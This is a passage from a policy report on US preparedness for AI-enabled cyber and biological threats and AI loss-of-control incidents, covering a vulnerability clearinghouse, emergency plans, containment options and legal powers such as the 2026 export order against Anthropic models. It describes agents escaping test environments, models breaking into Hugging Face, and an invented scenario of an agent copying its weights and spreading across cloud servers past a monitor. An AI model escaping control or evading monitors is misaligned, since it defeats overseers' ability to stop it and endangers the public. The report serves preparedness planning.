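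The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes how companies and agencies submit security flaws to the clearinghouse through a platform that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute helped build. Staff check that each flaw is real and that nobody else is already working on it. Government and industry engineers then decide which flaws are most urgent and help fix them. At the launch, officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks, which is essential because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to attackers.

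In August, CISA and the Treasury added a vulnerability-reporting tool that identifies duplicates and helps with validation (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026). Experts told Geller that the government's promises were overblown, though the programme could help organisations decide which vulnerabilities to fix first (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026).

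The White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before" but gave no figures for flaws received or repaired. Mozilla's monthly count of fixes is better evidence of progress than that announcement. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but cannot order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A software maker that ignores a report faces no penalty from the clearinghouse.

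Companies may also hesitate to submit flaws. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank that reports a weakness in its own systems could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. The clearinghouse relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is due to expire on 11 December. A senior official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed.

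### Small hospitals, banks and utilities

The hospital in the example needs help with installation more than another list of flaws. The order tells CISA to make defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get. It sets no target for how many organisations should receive them. It also provides no new money, and only asks the White House budget office to find out whether existing grants could pay for work that uses AI to detect flaws.

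The government has approved trusted partners for early access to powerful models but withholds their names, so outsiders can't tell whether they include any small hospitals or utilities. Even if they do, a hospital without security staff can do little with such a model. CISA could send people to help, but it has lost staff.

Before the order, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposed a one-time $500 million matching credit for using frontier models to find and reduce flaws in critical or widely used systems. The credit would help suppliers and large operators, but it would be less useful to a hospital that can't pay its share, so Congress would need to pay the full cost of installation for the poorest organisations.

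Tools that protect a system before anyone patches it could help. In November, OpenAI and Cisco released Shirudo, free software that uses AI-generated shields to block known attacks on Linux machines without taking them offline, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). This could sharply cut the hospital's 43 days of exposure on its Linux machines. Someone still has to install the software, and it doesn't protect equipment that runs other operating systems.

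The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* suggests that this kind of work is neglected because officials find it easier to justify acting against a few AI companies than improving thousands of ordinary institutions, which requires the normal processes of government to work better.

### Biological defences

Section 2 of the order deals only with computers, and the order has no equivalent section for biology. Most of the available defences against biological threats predate AI, and many would also be worth having against natural epidemics.

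Screening DNA orders is the defence that most directly stops an attacker. Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the DNA, and most people would have to buy it. A supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms, check who the customer is and refuse suspicious requests. The DNA is the kind of scarce input that Sytsma wants governments to control, because it stays scarce however many people have the AI model.

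A buyer can evade screening by splitting an order among several suppliers or finding one that does not screen. A model might also help to redesign a sequence so that screening software no longer recognises it. If suppliers learn of the technique before attackers do, they can update their software to catch redesigned sequences, much as Mozilla patches Firefox.

The federal government has relied on research funding to encourage suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. Biden's 2023 executive order led to a framework under which scientists with federal money would buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, four months after revoking that order, Trump told the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 then called for enforcing the requirement instead of trusting suppliers' own assurances. Conditions on federal grants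 don't apply to private buyers without federal funding, who are the greater worry.

Disease surveillance limits the damage if someone releases a pathogen. Laboratories can test sewage, hospital patients and travellers for unusual infections. If cases double every five days, detecting an outbreak 20 days earlier means four fewer doublings, so officials face one-sixteenth as many cases. Surveillance works whether the pathogen came from a laboratory or an animal, and officials don't need to know which AI model, if any, helped to make it.

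Vaccines and treatments take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the US public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which is longer than any current estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Toner therefore suggests work that can begin before anyone knows the pathogen, such as broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, a universal flu vaccine, spare manufacturing capacity and stockpiles of protective equipment. The government has reduced some of this capacity. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign quickly.

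It is unclear how much time is left. Toner thought the window for novices making known pathogens had already opened, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that defenders had more time than she feared, but it did not test newer models. AISI's estimate of the lag covers only hacking, so officials can't use it to predict when an open-weight model will match the best closed ones in biology.

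### Threats that leave little time

Defenders have the best prospects against software flaws, because a maker can copy a fix to millions of machines at almost no cost and a repaired flaw usually stays repaired. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively". That is plausible for a browser that updates itself and has a large security team. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* is more pessimistic about everyone else, because AI has increased the number of reported flaws much faster than anyone's ability to repair them. Some programmes that reward people for reporting flaws have had to close because of the backlog.

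Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's models in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk management, calls this overstated because hospitals cannot change their tactics in a week, as ransomware gangs can. The evidence on patching supports Papadatos's point about hospitals.

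Biological attacks are harder to defend against than cyberattacks. Every person needs a mask or a dose of vaccine, and people die while factories are making them. Screening and surveillance can be set up in advance, but a new pathogen that spreads quickly would still do great damage before a vaccine arrived. Delaying the release of a model with dangerous biological abilities is therefore more valuable than an equal delay for a model that finds software flaws.

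The time available to strengthen defences can end at once if someone steals a model's weights, because the thief doesn't have to wait for an open-weight model with the same capability. Faster AI research would shorten that time more gradually. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* warns that if AI systems greatly speed up the development of their successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than society can adjust.

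Toner does not extend her argument to loss of control. People have long experience of adapting to tools that criminals can use, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The danger also begins inside the developer's own computers, before anyone else has the capability. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and Hugging Face could not have known to prepare for it from any estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind.

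## Emergency plans and exercises

Some attacks and accidents will get past even good defences. An emergency plan settles in advance who acts and on what information, so that officials don't have to work this out while the damage grows. CISA advises other organisations on such plans, but it had none ready in 2026 when a contractor exposed government credentials on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The agency, which had lost a third of its staff, wrote its playbook while dealing with the leak, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The US agency that defends federal networks*.

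### What a plan contains

A plan begins with triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that start a planned response. A good trigger is something that a particular person can observe and would know to report. "Loss of control" is too vague. "A developer finds its agent active on an outside computer that nobody authorised it to use" is specific enough, but it might happen too often. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of agents may have escaped their test environments last summer. If every escape set off an alert to a senior official, officials would soon start ignoring the alerts.

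Severity levels can help officials decide who should handle an AI escape, with minor ones going to a duty officer and serious ones to the White House. The federal scale for cyber incidents runs from 0 to 5, and an incident at level 3 or above counts as significant and calls for a coordinated national response.

The plan also names a lead agency, which settles disputes and takes on the jobs no other agency wants. A notification list gives the names of the people to call and their deputies, with phone numbers that work on weekends. In the loss-of-control scenario that Wasil and colleagues describe, some employees worry about the new model's implications for national security, but they don't know whom to contact or what it would take to be believed.

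Actions agreed in advance take the most preparation. In a presentation, Robert Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon's cloud business, advises organisations to draw up a decision tree for containing each AI system. He has them work out what they can isolate without halting normal operations, and what they would lose by doing nothing. A hospital that does this might find that disconnecting its AI scheduling system would also stop admissions, and arrange a paper substitute.

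The last parts of a plan cover public communication and recovery. Someone has to speak for the government while the facts are still uncertain, and someone has to decide when a system is safe to switch back on. That decision is harder with AI because the company that wants to restart the model usually also holds the evidence about its safety.

### Existing federal plans

The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, points out that "reporting is not response" and that no federal plan covers an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. In an AI emergency, officials would have to adapt plans written for other disasters.

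| Plan | Version | Who leads | Built for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **National Response Framework** | Fourth edition, October 2019 | FEMA, the disaster agency, coordinates | Any disaster in which states need federal help |
| **National Cyber Incident Response Plan** | December 2016, with a draft update from December 2024 | CISA helps victims, the FBI investigates, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence supplies intelligence | Significant cyber incidents |
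| **Biological Incident Annex** | 2023 revision of a 2017 document | The health department leads the medical response, and the FBI investigates suspected attacks | Natural, accidental and deliberate outbreaks |

The National Response Framework groups federal help into 15 functions, such as transport, communications and medical care, and applies regardless of what caused the disaster. If an AI-enabled attack cut off electricity in Ohio, FEMA could send generators without knowing which model the attackers had used. But US disaster aid depends on unaffected regions sending people and supplies to the affected one. In *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), the retired army officer George Franco warns that an AI-enabled attack could cause crises in many places at once and leave each community largely on its own. He recommends local stockpiles and ways of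 running essential services by hand. Such local measures are more important because President Trump ordered in March 2025 that states and local governments take on more responsibility for preparedness, but no state can stop a model that is running in another.

The cyber plan comes closest to fitting an AI emergency. It has a severity scale and separates helping victims from catching the attacker. For a significant incident, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate their work. The plan would fit well if criminals used a model to break into banks. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a CISA alert of 30 November, which found that AI attack tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses. The tools increase the speed of attacks and the number of targets. The plan's main problem would therefore be a shortage of specialists to help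 so many victims at once.

The cyber plan fits worse when the AI system itself is the problem. A cyber incident targets a computer or its data, whereas in a control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define it, the AI system is the source of the trouble and there may be no hacking. Their examples include an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves machinery when it should not. The FBI's role in the cyber plan is to find and disrupt whoever is behind an attack, which helps little if there is no attacker. The developer's role is also awkward, because its system caused the incident and its engineers understand that system best.

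The biological annex would work much as intended after an AI-assisted attack, because patients need the same care whether or not the attacker used a chatbot. But the annex gives AI developers no role, so someone would have to arrange their help during the outbreak. Investigators would want the attacker's conversations with the model, and if other people were asking the same questions, officials would want the developer to block them within hours.

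All three plans also start too late to handle a warning. Suppose a developer tells officials that its unreleased model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The warning fits none of the plans well, because no one is ill and no network is down. Wasil and colleagues noted in 2024 that the National Preparedness Report, the federal government's regular review of its readiness for disasters, did not mention AI risks. They recommended separate plans for specific AI scenarios, each with its own triggers.

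### The AI Action Plan and the October practices

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 took a more modest approach, adding AI to existing plans. It called for "prudent planning" so that the failure of an AI system does as little damage as possible to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The Action Plan directed NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response standards. It also called for changes to CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which standardise how civilian agencies respond to attacks and software flaws. Under the revised playbooks, an agency's security chief would consult its AI chief and CAISI.

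This would help an agency whose own AI system fails or comes under attack, but it would do less about a private company's model that causes trouble elsewhere. CNAS therefore wanted AI companies to help revise the playbooks. It also suggested discussing with other countries, including adversaries, how best to respond to AI incidents in real time.

Progress has been slow. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The programme (NIST, 2026) includes a talk by Saul on the four standard phases of incident response: preparation; detection and analysis; containment and recovery; and review. He argued that each phase needs rethinking when the target of an attack is a model or an agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the workshop report in November. Sixteen months after the Action Plan, it still listed updating NIST's main incident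 response guide as future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, the businesses that deploy their models, and users.

The most concrete federal product so far is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026. They are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and they follow the order of an incident:

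- **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff ready to respond.
- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and protect the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** collect and keep evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government, and inform the public.

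Under the first practice, a developer writes a control policy that sets out its response to particular scenarios, and automates as much of that response as it can. This is close to a trigger with a pre-agreed action, and it matters because an agent can do a great deal before a manager can step in. The second practice covers drills, a way for outsiders to report an agent they find on their systems, and criteria for scoring how serious an incident is. The agencies left a common severity scale for future work. Until they publish one, developers may rate similar incidents differently, which would make it hard for officials to decide which reports to read first.

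The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that did not become control incidents but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The practices count an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company, but the NSA's announcement describes control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts" (NSA 2026). If an agent broke through internal controls and was caught before it got any further, a developer that had read only the announcement might not count it as a control incident.

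Hoefer says that after an incident, developers should use tamper-proof logs to reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want company executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. The agencies also caution against relying only on other AI systems to watch an agent, which would be a large change for frontier companies. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October that these companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because the companies produce far more data than people can read.

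The practices are good advice for developers, but they don't give the government a plan for what officials should do after a company calls them.

### Proposals for loss of control

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation that does much of its work for the government, have tried to fill in that part. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani et al., 2025) divides the response into detection, escalation and containment, much as Wasil and colleagues do.

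Detection is difficult partly because governments and companies have not agreed on what loss of control means. If a model deceives its testers or tries to copy itself, that might be an early warning or a one-off oddity. The RAND researchers want shared definitions and agreed warning signs, so that two companies seeing the same behaviour would reach the same conclusion. Wasil and colleagues rely more on people. They propose government auditors who would work like the resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and might hear about a problem before any test reveals it.

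An engineer who notices a problem needs a way to reach an official who can act, and both proposals call for settling that route beforehand. Commercial pressure is part of the obstacle, because raising the alarm may delay a launch worth a great deal of money. A trigger can make reporting easier, because the engineer only has to say that a stated condition has been met, without persuading anyone that a catastrophe is coming.

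The containment proposals depend heavily on acting early. A second RAND paper, Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), examines what governments could try if a hostile AI system had already spread around the world. It considers electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems built to hunt the rogue one. None looks dependable, and the first two would do enormous damage to the people they were meant to protect. The scenario may never happen, but the paper gives good reason to fund preparation for the first hours of an incident, when the options are cheaper and more likely to work.

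Escalation plans are much less open than containment plans to the objection that nobody can plan in detail for a system that does not exist yet and may be cleverer than the planners. Officials will need a duty officer, a list of phone numbers and a settled lead agency whatever the system can do. The objection is fair for containment, where any given technical measure might fail.

### Ways to contain an agent

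Responders can revoke an agent's access, isolate the computers it is using, or ask cloud providers to act together. Which of these will work depends on where the model is running. If an agent is active on an outside server but its model still runs on the developer's machines, the developer can stop it by cutting the connection. AISI stopped its misbehaving agents within about an hour of noticing them because it controlled the runs. If someone, or the agent itself, has copied the model's weights elsewhere, the developer can't stop that copy by cutting the connection.

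**Revoking access** means cancelling the passwords, digital keys and accounts that the agent uses. It is fast and often reversible, so it is a sensible first step even when responders are unsure what is happening. But responders can revoke only the credentials they know about. Saul recommends that, before an incident, organisations catalogue all the accounts and keys their software uses, because few could produce such a list in an hour. Revoking a shared key can also cut off customers who did nothing wrong.

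**Isolating computers** means disconnecting them from the network. This can stop an agent even if it holds credentials that nobody has found. But the owner has to agree, and may be a company that has never heard of the developer and sees no sign of trouble. Switching a machine off may erase the record of what the agent was doing, so responders prefer to disconnect it and leave it running, if it has no other way to communicate. Disconnecting a machine can also interrupt work that people depend on.

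**Coordinating cloud providers** matters most if the weights have left the developer. Frontier models need many expensive, specialised chips, and most such chips are in data centres. A cloud provider can look for unusual use of its chips and suspend an account under its terms of service. But providers can't see each other's customers, so an agent stopped at one may still be running at another. Smaller or foreign providers may also be slow to respond. Within a single cloud service, the provider is responsible for securing the underlying machines and the customer for securing what it runs on them. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX After-Action Report* (2024), on a national exercise in which attackers exploited cloud systems in the food and farming industry, put this shared responsibility first among its findings. The exercise did not involve a runaway AI, but the same uncertainty over who should act would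 slow the response to one.

CNAS wants AI companies to join the information-sharing centre for AI security that the Action Plan proposed. If cloud providers joined too, one of them could warn the rest within minutes. Members could also agree beforehand on what evidence a provider needs before it suspends a customer, so that lawyers wouldn't have to settle the question during an emergency.

### An agent on outside servers

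The following case is invented, but most of its delays have a precedent in 2026. On a Friday evening, an AI company is testing how well a new agent can hack. The agent escapes the test environment and reaches servers that a small business rents from an American cloud provider. By midnight it is running on those servers and on others at a second provider overseas.

In the first hours, the company's AI monitor flags some of the agent's activity as unusual but does not stop the test. An engineer may see the alert that night or on Monday. AISI took three days to notice that its agents were acting against outsiders. The small business might notice a higher bill at the end of the month. The first provider might notice heavy use of its chips, but a good new customer could use them just as heavily. No government agency knows about the agent's activity at this stage.

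Suppose the number of copies doubles every day. For each original copy, the engineer would face two copies after one day, eight after three days, and 1,024 after ten. A shortage of suitable chips would probably slow this growth long before the tenth day, but noticing the problem days late would still do more harm than responding an hour late.

On Saturday morning, the engineer sees the alert and calls the head of security. If the company follows the October practices, it already has a control policy, so staff end the test, save the logs and cancel every credential the agent held. They then have to find out whether the agent is still calling the company's own model, in which case they can stop it now, or has taken a copy of the weights. They find a large, unexplained data transfer and have to assume that the agent copied the weights.

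At noon on Saturday, the company decides to tell the government, though no general federal law requires it to. It could call CISA, which helps victims of cyberattacks, or the FBI, which investigates them. The October practices also direct reports to NIST and the NSA, and the White House task force wants to hear about incidents too. A cautious company would report the same facts to all five. None of the published plans specifies which of them takes charge.

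On Saturday afternoon, the company's lawyers phone the first cloud provider, which can suspend the small business's account and probably would if it believed the caller. The overseas provider does not answer. The FBI could ask a US court to let it act against machines in the United States, as it has done to remove malicious software from private computers, but it needs another government's help to act abroad. CISA's directives do not bind private providers. Lawyers would be arguing for the first time over whether any official could order a private provider to shut down its servers.

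On Saturday evening, the National Security Council has to decide how serious the incident is. The agent has used somebody else's servers and, so far as anyone knows, harmed nobody. That might rate as a low-level incident on the federal cyber scale, which was designed around damage and hostile intent. But the developer's safety team thinks the agent could break into a hospital network if it tried. The cyber plan lets officials weigh likely harm, but it has no method for judging what an AI agent is likely to do. The developer employs the people best able to make that judgment, and CAISI may never have tested this version of the model.

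On Sunday, a journalist calls. The company wants to say the situation is under control, but officials can't tell whether this is true because they have seen only the logs the company sent. If officials say nothing, owners of other servers won't know to look for the agent. But if they give details too early, they may frighten the public over an agent that is already inactive, or help criminals who want a copy of the weights. The National Response Framework has arrangements for joint public statements, but somebody has to invoke them.

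The following week, the overseas provider finally suspends its customer, and no one can find any more copies. Some may still exist, since the search only limits how many are likely to remain in the places responders looked. The October practices advise the company to verify and strengthen containment before it resumes work with the agent. The company's executives decide whether to resume, and no plan makes an official responsible for approving or refusing that decision, or for still looking for copies six months later.

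The scenario could go much better without any new scientific discovery. A monitor with the authority to stop the test would have ended it on Friday night, and a duty officer with a clear mandate would have avoided most of Saturday's delay.

### What exercises have tested

In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through the decisions they would make in an invented emergency. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which plans with companies, led the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security to include private companies. It took place in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. According to CISA, more than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours working through how their organisations would share information and coordinate during a simulated cybersecurity incident involving an AI-enabled system.

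CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise that year, which tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems. The finished playbook came out in January 2025. A commentary in CyberScoop highlighted its checklist of what companies should voluntarily share, from first detection to technical analysis, and its clearer arrangements for coordinating federal, private and international responders.

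The checklist is useful because a company under pressure can follow it without first deciding what the government might want to know. But the exercises concerned the security of AI systems, and the playbook is mostly about sharing information. Practicing how to protect an AI system from an attacker does not show whether the same people could stop an AI system that was carrying out an attack.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025) come closer to that problem. In a scenario called Robot Insurgency, players act as senior national security officials during a wave of cyberattacks on American infrastructure, without knowing at first whether a foreign government or uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. Players spent much of the discussion on that question, since officials might threaten or retaliate against a government but might want the same government's help against a runaway system.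 The exercise pointed to a need for people who can quickly analyse an AI-driven attack, and for plans and lines of communication that exist before it begins. The 2016 cyber plan includes intelligence support to identify attackers, but it was written when planners did not have to consider an attack with no human behind it.

Exercises can also be small and cheap. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system that goes wrong in a high-stakes setting. An hour is too short to test a national plan, but it is long enough to reveal whether an agency's managers are each relying on someone else to switch the system off.

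Tabletop exercises are good at exposing misunderstandings of this kind. They cannot show that a containment measure works, because the players only have to say that they would cut off the servers. They also cannot show how likely the scenario is, because its designers made it up, and the designers may even choose one that suits the plan they already have. The players are usually the people most interested in the subject, they are all in one room, and they know that the exercise will soon be over. A single session also cannot show whether a playbook helps, because a group that does well with one might have done just as well without it.

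Agencies can answer some of these questions with more realistic exercises. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026) that agencies need military-style exercises because checklists and written plans miss operational weaknesses. In FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* (2026), Kathy Hsu similarly argues that completed security assessments cannot establish that today's defences and procedures will work together. She proposes that agencies and infrastructure operators use shared criteria for their exercises.

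For the scenario above, an exercise could begin with an unannounced call on a Saturday and measure how long it takes to reach someone who can make a decision. The developer could then release a harmless program onto servers that two cloud providers had set aside, to test whether the providers could find and stop it. Participants have reason to prefer a tabletop exercise, because a live one would cost more and might embarrass them. Wasil and colleagues propose revising the plans after each drill. Repeating the drill a few months later would show whether the revisions had shortened the time needed to reach a decision-maker.

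## Legal powers to restrict or stop an AI system

In the hypothetical case of an agent loose on rented servers, nobody knew whether an official could order the cloud providers to act. That doubt is realistic, since Congress has never passed a law that lets an official stop a company from training, releasing or running an AI system because it is dangerous. Officials have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as wartime production or export control.

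A president could also issue an order that no statute authorizes. Harry Truman did this in April 1952 when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled about eight weeks later that he had no such power. An unlawful order against an AI company might also stay in effect long enough to make a difference, if the company obeyed it during the court case.

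### Existing powers

Six kinds of law come closest. None of them clearly allows an official to halt a training run at an American company.

| Power | Pause training | Withhold a model | Hand over information | Shut down a running system | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Production Act** | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes, if the power is in force | Doubtful | Days to weeks |
| **Emergency economic powers** | Only with a foreign link | From foreign buyers | Yes, about foreign dealings | Only with a foreign link | Hours to days |
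| **Export controls** | No, but they can bar foreign staff | From foreigners | Partly | Indirectly | Hours |
| **Communications emergency power** | No | No | No | Perhaps, in war or the threat of war | Hours |
| **Disaster law** | No | No | No | No | Days |
| **Criminal computer law** | No | No | Yes, with a warrant or subpoena | Particular machines, with a warrant | Hours to days |

The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to make companies produce more. In March 2020, Trump used it to make General Motors prioritize federal orders for ventilators. The Act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities, so an official might try to stop a training run by assigning its chips to someone else. But the Act allows control of the civilian market only for materials that are scarce and essential to national defense, and a judge would probably ask what shortage the order relieved.

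The Act's power to demand information is firmer. Biden's 2023 reporting rule relied on it, and anyone who wilfully refuses such a demand risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Both powers are temporary. Congress's last long renewal, in 2018, ran until 30 September 2025, so officials can use them now only if a later extension is in force.

In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Act to make the company supply its Claude models without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This would have removed a developer's limits on a system rather than stopping the system. Anthropic would have had grounds to refuse, because federal rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms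 of sale.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis of most US sanctions. After declaring a national emergency, a president can use it to block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but the threat must come largely from abroad. The Act therefore suits a case where a foreign state steals a model's weights, but not one where an American company loses control of its own system. It also exempts information and personal communications, and in 2020 federal judges relied on those exemptions when they blocked parts of Trump's action against the video app TikTok. An AI company would argue that a model's answers are information too. The 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, which rested on the same Act, is a more helpful precedent for the government. The government could probably use the Act to keep a Chinese developer from selling AI services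 in the United States.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close wire communication facilities, but only after proclaiming a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States. The president can close radio transmitters in a lesser emergency, but that would do little to restrict an AI system. No president has used section 706 against the internet, and a court would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a wire communication facility. Even if it does, cutting its connections would keep outsiders from reaching a model but would not stop the computers inside from running it.

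Disaster law is the weakest legal basis for restricting or stopping an AI system. The Stafford Act funds help to states and lets the president direct federal agencies to provide it, but it gives officials no authority over a company whose model caused the disaster.

Under criminal law, agents who show a judge probable cause that someone has committed a crime can get a warrant within hours to search or seize a particular server. Section 4 of the June 2026 order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases in which people use AI to break into computers, but it creates no new offences, as Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) notes.

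The main hacking law has gaps when the intruder is an AI agent. Ropes & Gray note that the Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Van Buren* (2021). Under that decision, people entitled to use part of a system do not break the law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. An agent that misuses a payment account it has permission to operate might therefore fall outside the law. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had no such permission, but prosecutors would still face the problem of proving a person's intent. In any case, prosecuting a past act does not give anyone a say in whether the company trains its next model.

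### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving foreigners anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

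Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department calls this kind of notice an "is informed" letter. It immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company, without public consultation. The department had often used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said the method was not new but called the breadth of this order unprecedented.

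The two sides disagree about what prompted the directive, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only a few minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) adds that officials gave the company only verbal evidence, and that the US government helped test the safeguards in the weeks before launch. Those tests evidently did not settle how good the safeguards needed to be.

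Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither ground fitted well, because the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also never treated the use of software over the internet as an export, and had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that such use was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the law did not already cover it.

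A court would probably let the government control the weights, since a foreigner who receives them can run the model anywhere. It would be less likely to agree that a customer in Toronto who types a question has received an export. The 2018 Act gives the government a procedural advantage by exempting decisions under it from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

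Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the process in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as they understood the Act to require, and whether it had judged competing models by the same standard. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one.

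Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the department let selected organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both models, after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. A customer with developers in Canada did sue, as *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. But the order lasted 18 days, which left judges little time to rule on it.

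Export law can evidently take a closed model off the market within hours. But it cut off every user mainly because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. Under the same order, a developer that checks nationality could keep serving Americans, including criminals.

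The order also did not stop Anthropic from continuing training or its American employees from using the models internally. It locked out only foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that they may have included researchers the company needed to fix the problem. An export order would be a poor tool for a system that is dangerous inside the company, such as the runaway research model in Wasil and colleagues' scenario.

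The threat of a restriction may influence developers more than the law behind it. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI that month to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, beginning with a small group of approved organisations. The June order rules out using its review framework as a mandatory licence, but this may not reassure developers who saw a competitor lose its best product on a Friday evening.

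### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them.

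Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave departments that depended on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

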